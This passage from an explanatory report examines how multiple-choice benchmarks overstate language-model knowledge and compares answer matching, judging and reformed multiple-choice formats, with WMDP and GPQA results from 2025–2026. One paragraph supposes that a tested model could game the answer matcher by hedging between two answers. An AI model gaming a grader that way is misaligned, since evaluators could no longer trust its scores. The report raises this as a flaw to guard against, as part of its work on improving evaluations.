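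xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 90.9% on WMDP's biology items and 87.3% on its chemistry items. Cues make little difference to scores this high. Corrected for blind guessing, 90.9% implies that the model knows 88% of the biology answers. If cues gave away 30% of the items, the figure would be 83%. The more important uncertainty at this level is whether knowing the answers would help someone build a weapon.

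xAI treats WMDP as a safety-threshold test, meaning that a high score is a sign of possible danger. It also reports 87.0% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which the model must find the most important mistake in a laboratory procedure, but treats this only as an indicator of general scientific ability. The reason is the content, since ProtocolQA isn't about weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, again lists both tests.

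Other evaluators have moved toward formats that make guessing harder. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) converted one biology benchmark to short written answers graded by a model, but kept a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. It also used tests in which the model must select every correct option, as in some of the altered Polish exams. Five options allow 31 possible selections, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time.

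SecureBio, an organization that develops biosecurity tests, used several formats when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52.0% on a virology test and 53.2% on World Class Bio, a test of rare expert knowledge with written answers. SecureBio also gave it computer-based design tasks, and three biologists spent about 22 hours in conversation with it. Cues in the answer options can't easily explain agreement between such different tests. SecureBio reported refusals separately, because a model that declines to answer can otherwise appear to lack knowledge. An older model, Opus 4, refused more than 90% of one test.

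RAND, a research institute, gave models the same questions about choosing biological design tools in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Comparing the results shows how far a model's score falls without the options.

Some reports provide too little information to judge whether cues matter. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes Google DeepMind for concluding that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities while sharing results from only six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that model reports generally did a poor job of providing sample questions and describing test conditions. Developers have good reason to keep hazardous questions private, but they could publish a choices-only score without revealing them.

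## GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro graded without options

A model that never sees the options can't use any cues they contain, but its written answers are harder to grade because a right answer can take many forms. Multiple choice became popular partly because a program can mark it. Chandak and colleagues argue that language models can now grade written answers well enough to make multiple choice unnecessary for many purposes. They tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems, on MMLU-Pro, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

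### How answer matching works

In answer matching, the model being tested gets the question without the options and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, gets the question, that answer and a reference answer, usually the text of the correct option. It decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. The tested model's answer has to contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers have to agree within 1%, so 9.8 matches a reference of 9.81 but 9.7 doesn't.

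Researchers also use language models as judges, which grade responses without a reference answer. Judging requires knowledge of the subject, whereas matching a response to a reference answer often requires only recognizing a paraphrase or converting a unit.

Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference. Suppose a question asks for a network in which the shortest route between two points has a given length. Many networks qualify, and a program can quickly measure the shortest route in any of them. Comparing the answer with a reference network is harder and could reject a correct answer that differs from the reference.

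### Producing an answer and picking one out

In free response, a model has to produce any one of the correct answers to a question, while in multiple choice it is given one correct answer along with several wrong ones and has to pick out the correct one.

Anyone who can reliably check answers can answer multiple-choice questions by checking each option in turn. The reverse isn't true, because a multiple-choice question guarantees that one option is right. Someone who has only a vague idea that Canberra is in Australia can choose it as Australia's capital over Paris, Cairo and Lima, but couldn't say whether "Sydney" would be a correct answer.

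When a question has only one correct answer, producing it is at least as hard as checking a response, since a model that can produce the answer can compare any response with it. When many answers are correct, producing one can be easier than checking one. For example, drawing two networks with different structures is trivial, since one can be given more lines than the other, but telling whether two given networks differ in structure can be difficult.

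Models scored much higher on MMLU-Pro and MATH when they chose from options than when they had to produce an answer. Even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered both benchmarks, judging by their multiple-choice scores, but models with 32 billion parameters got only about 60% without options.

### Agreement with the true grade on MATH

MATH is useful for comparing grading methods because a program can determine the true grade by checking whether two mathematical expressions are equal. It also has a multiple-choice version. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems and measured how often each method's grade matched the program's.

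The percentage of identical verdicts can be misleading. If a model gets 70% of the problems right, a grader that passes everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's pi corrects for this:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders pass shares p and q of the answers, and m = (p + q)/2 is their average, then

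Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)².

Like Cohen's kappa, pi is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the grader that passes everything, p = 0.7, q = 1 and m = 0.85, so Pₑ is 0.745 and pi is −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
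| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Comparing the likelihoods of the options | 0.07 |

With a reference answer, a tiny model graded far more accurately than a huge one without it.

Lucky guesses alone can't explain why pi is so low for ordinary multiple choice. If a model solved 52% of the problems and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, pi would still be about 0.75. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the true grade disagreed, the model had picked the correct option but failed to produce the answer without the options.

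The comparison somewhat favors answer matching, however. The matcher and the program graded the same written answer, while multiple choice required a new attempt at the problem. A model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time, so even two free-response attempts wouldn't agree perfectly. But this random variation should produce disagreements in both directions about equally often, and the observed disagreements were very lopsided.

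When the model judged each option separately, it got the point only if it accepted the key and rejected every distractor. The average score was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but pi was only 0.43 because the method often credited the wrong problems. Chandak and colleagues consider "none of the above" a variation on the same task.

Comparing likelihoods did worst, perhaps because the model can't work through the problem before its answer is scored. O'Brien and colleagues used this kind of scoring for their cloze version of WMDP. It may work better there because the questions mostly require facts instead of calculation. Still, the result on MATH is another reason not to treat a chance-level cloze score as proof that a model lacks the knowledge.

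### Human grading on two harder benchmarks

Answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions are often phrases or sentences, which a simple program can't grade, so two of the researchers graded answers from four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. On MMLU-Pro, they graded 200 answers from each model, each to a different question. On GPQA Diamond, all four models answered all 198 questions, giving 792 answers. The graders used web searches and calculators, and spent about one minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA Diamond question.

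The two graders also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. Both considered 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 GPQA questions suitable.

On these questions, DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. In more than 80% of their errors, the strongest of these judges accepted an answer that people had rejected.

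This is good evidence that models can match answers as well as people can. It doesn't show that the grades are correct, because the people also graded by comparing each response with the reference. If the reference is wrong, the person and the matcher will both reject a correct answer, and a judge that accepts it will count as mistaken. GPQA Diamond has a reputation for reliable answer keys, so this problem is probably small there.

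### Scores, rankings and costs

Chandak and colleagues then tested 17 models with and without options. Without options, scores on the 126 GPQA questions fell by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only 60%. These models were released in 2025 or earlier, so the 60% is out of date.

For the best model, lucky guesses account for about 10 of those points. The rest is the kind of gain Raman and colleagues measured on 15 benchmarks.

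Some rankings changed too. Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, which Chandak and colleagues attribute to the developers' focus on chat.

They marked which changes were statistically significant. This matters because a score of 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. Changing the matcher didn't significantly alter any ranking. But when they included the MMLU-Pro questions that don't work well without options, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably.

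Balepur and Rudinger found that model rankings stayed stable on their contrast set, but the models in that test still chose between options. Removing the options changes the task, so a model can fall in the ranking even if it never relied on cues.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and it cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost comes from generating the answers, and models wrote longer answers when given options. They typically tried to solve the problem first and, if their result wasn't listed, started again or went through the options one by one.

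### Questions that need their options

Many multiple-choice questions, like the one about penguins, are unclear without their options. DeepSeek-V3 rated MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions on whether they were clear without options, and about 5,500 passed. The human graders then rejected 38% of their sample from that group, so only roughly 30% of the benchmark might be usable without options. Filtering removed 36% of GPQA Diamond's questions.

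Questions with numerical answers were more likely to be kept, so the MMLU-Pro subset leans toward science and mathematics and has far fewer questions about law, psychology and history. A lower score on this subset therefore applies to a narrower range of subjects than the original benchmark covers.

Questions with several correct answers are also hard to grade by answer matching, because a benchmark that tries to list them all as references may miss some. The method is unsuitable for tasks such as translation, summarization and most programming, where good answers can differ too much to be judged against a reference, and programs are better tested by running them.

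A model might also learn to exploit the matcher. The instructions allow a response to include correct answers beyond the reference, so a model unsure between two answers could give both and be marked correct if the matcher misses the wrong one. This would be a new form of testwiseness, and Chandak and colleagues didn't test how well matchers resist it. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers would be suspicious of a model that does well only with a matcher.

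### Repairing multiple choice instead

A few months earlier, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) had argued in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* for reforming multiple choice rather than abandoning it. They agree that it is a poor test of how well models write answers, and that benchmarks use it too much. It made up 71% of the tasks in the report on GPT-4, though few users ask models to choose from a list. It is also unsuitable when the right answer is a matter of opinion. In one study they cite, people rated a distractor as the most plausible option on more than 20% of common-sense items.

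Some real tasks consist of comparing answers, such as ranking search results or judging other models' work. Multiple choice is a natural test of those skills and is easy to score. For other purposes, Balepur and colleagues recommend two formats from education. In constructed response, the format used in answer matching, the model writes a short answer without options. In explained multiple choice, the model picks an option and justifies it.

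In their example, the question is what heat, light and sound are all forms of. The model picks "fuel", but its explanation correctly calls them forms of energy. It would get no credit on an ordinary test, while a grader who reads the explanation could give some. The reverse case, where a weak explanation can reveal that a correct choice was lucky, matters more for testwiseness. But someone has to grade the explanation, and like a reasoning trace, it may not reflect how the model chose.

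They also suggest scoring methods that discourage guessing:

- Negative marking takes off points for wrong answers and lets the model decline to answer.
- Probability scoring asks how confident the model is in each option.
- Elimination scoring has the model cross out wrong options until it is unsure.

Schools seldom use these methods, partly because they can make students anxious, which Balepur and colleagues don't consider a problem for language models.

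Such methods reward a model for recognizing what it doesn't know, but they don't remove cues. Negative marking, like the correction for guessing, cancels out only blind guesses. Under elimination scoring, a model could earn credit for crossing out distractors because of their style.

Other proposals address the questions themselves. Researchers could follow educators' rubrics when writing questions, replace leaked ones regularly, and have the same author write the key and the distractors. Using a single author should help with benchmarks like HellaSwag, although the trained choices-only classifier could often find the key even when one model had written all the options.

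Item response theory, the family of statistical methods that includes Fei and colleagues' model, can help find faulty items. It estimates each model's ability, each item's difficulty, and how well each item separates strong models from weak ones. If only the strongest model answers an item correctly, the item is probably hard, but if only the weakest does, the answer key may be wrong. Counting correct answers would miss this difference because the count is one in both cases.

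Balepur and colleagues also want questions that are easy for people but hard for models, because anyone can then see where a model went wrong. One of their examples is how many characters who aren't pets live in SpongeBob's neighborhood. Viewers of the cartoon can count them, but GPT-4o gave the wrong answer.

Both proposals favor short written answers for testing knowledge, but they differ mainly over where to put the effort. Chandak and colleagues think that writing questions with one clear answer may be easier than writing better distractors. Evidence from HellaSwag, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA supports this view, because repairs to the options repeatedly left cues or created new flaws. But their approach leaves out many questions in law and history, where better multiple-choice items would still be useful.

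### What developers reported in late 2026

The results that accompanied OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 still included GPQA Diamond, but not MMLU or MMLU-Pro. They also included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, most of which require a short written answer.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | not listed |
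| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% |

Scores on GPQA Diamond differ by at most 3.4 points, or about seven questions. GPT-6 Astra leads there but trails all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam. The format can't be the only reason for the change in ranking, since the two tests also have different questions and the models could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

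Outside testers also kept using older multiple-choice benchmarks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of results from June 2026, covers GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the image benchmark MMMU. Fable 5 refused many questions, especially about biology and cybersecurity, so Vals AI passed those to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with this substitution, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

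By November, developers were putting more emphasis on completed work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with projects such as designing three working electronic devices and formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra's gains on multistep professional tasks, scientific research and legal assignments. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares the same model with its rivals on tests including a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, physics problems and factual knowledge.

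Some newer tests were designed without options. Chandak and colleagues point to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and BrowseComp, which requires searching the web. Their makers asked for questions with a single, indisputable, short answer that wouldn't change over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, so a test without options can also become too easy to separate the best models. Chandak and colleagues published a free-response version of GPQA Diamond along with their grades, but OpenAI's table lists only the standard name.

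### What a near-perfect score supports

A score of 96% on four-option questions leaves little room for guessing. The exact amount depends on g, the share of questions a model gets right with options among those it couldn't answer without them. If the model guesses blindly, g is 0.25, and the standard correction lowers 96% to 95%. If a model scores 80% with options and 60% without them, its g is 0.5, assuming it also picks the correct option on every question it can answer without options. At that rate, a model that scores 96% with options can answer 92% of the questions without them. Even if g were 0.75, it could answer 84%.

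A score this high is therefore good evidence that the model knows most of the material, provided it answered the questions itself and hadn't memorized them. It may well have memorized them, since they have been public for years. The score is poor evidence that one leading model is better than another, because a few ambiguous questions or wrong answers in the key could account for the difference.

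The model's error rate without options is also uncertain. For a score of 96%, the three values of g imply error rates of 5%, 8% and 16%, and users who ask questions without listing answers would notice the difference. Developers could measure this error rate directly by running their models on the 126 GPQA questions that work without options.
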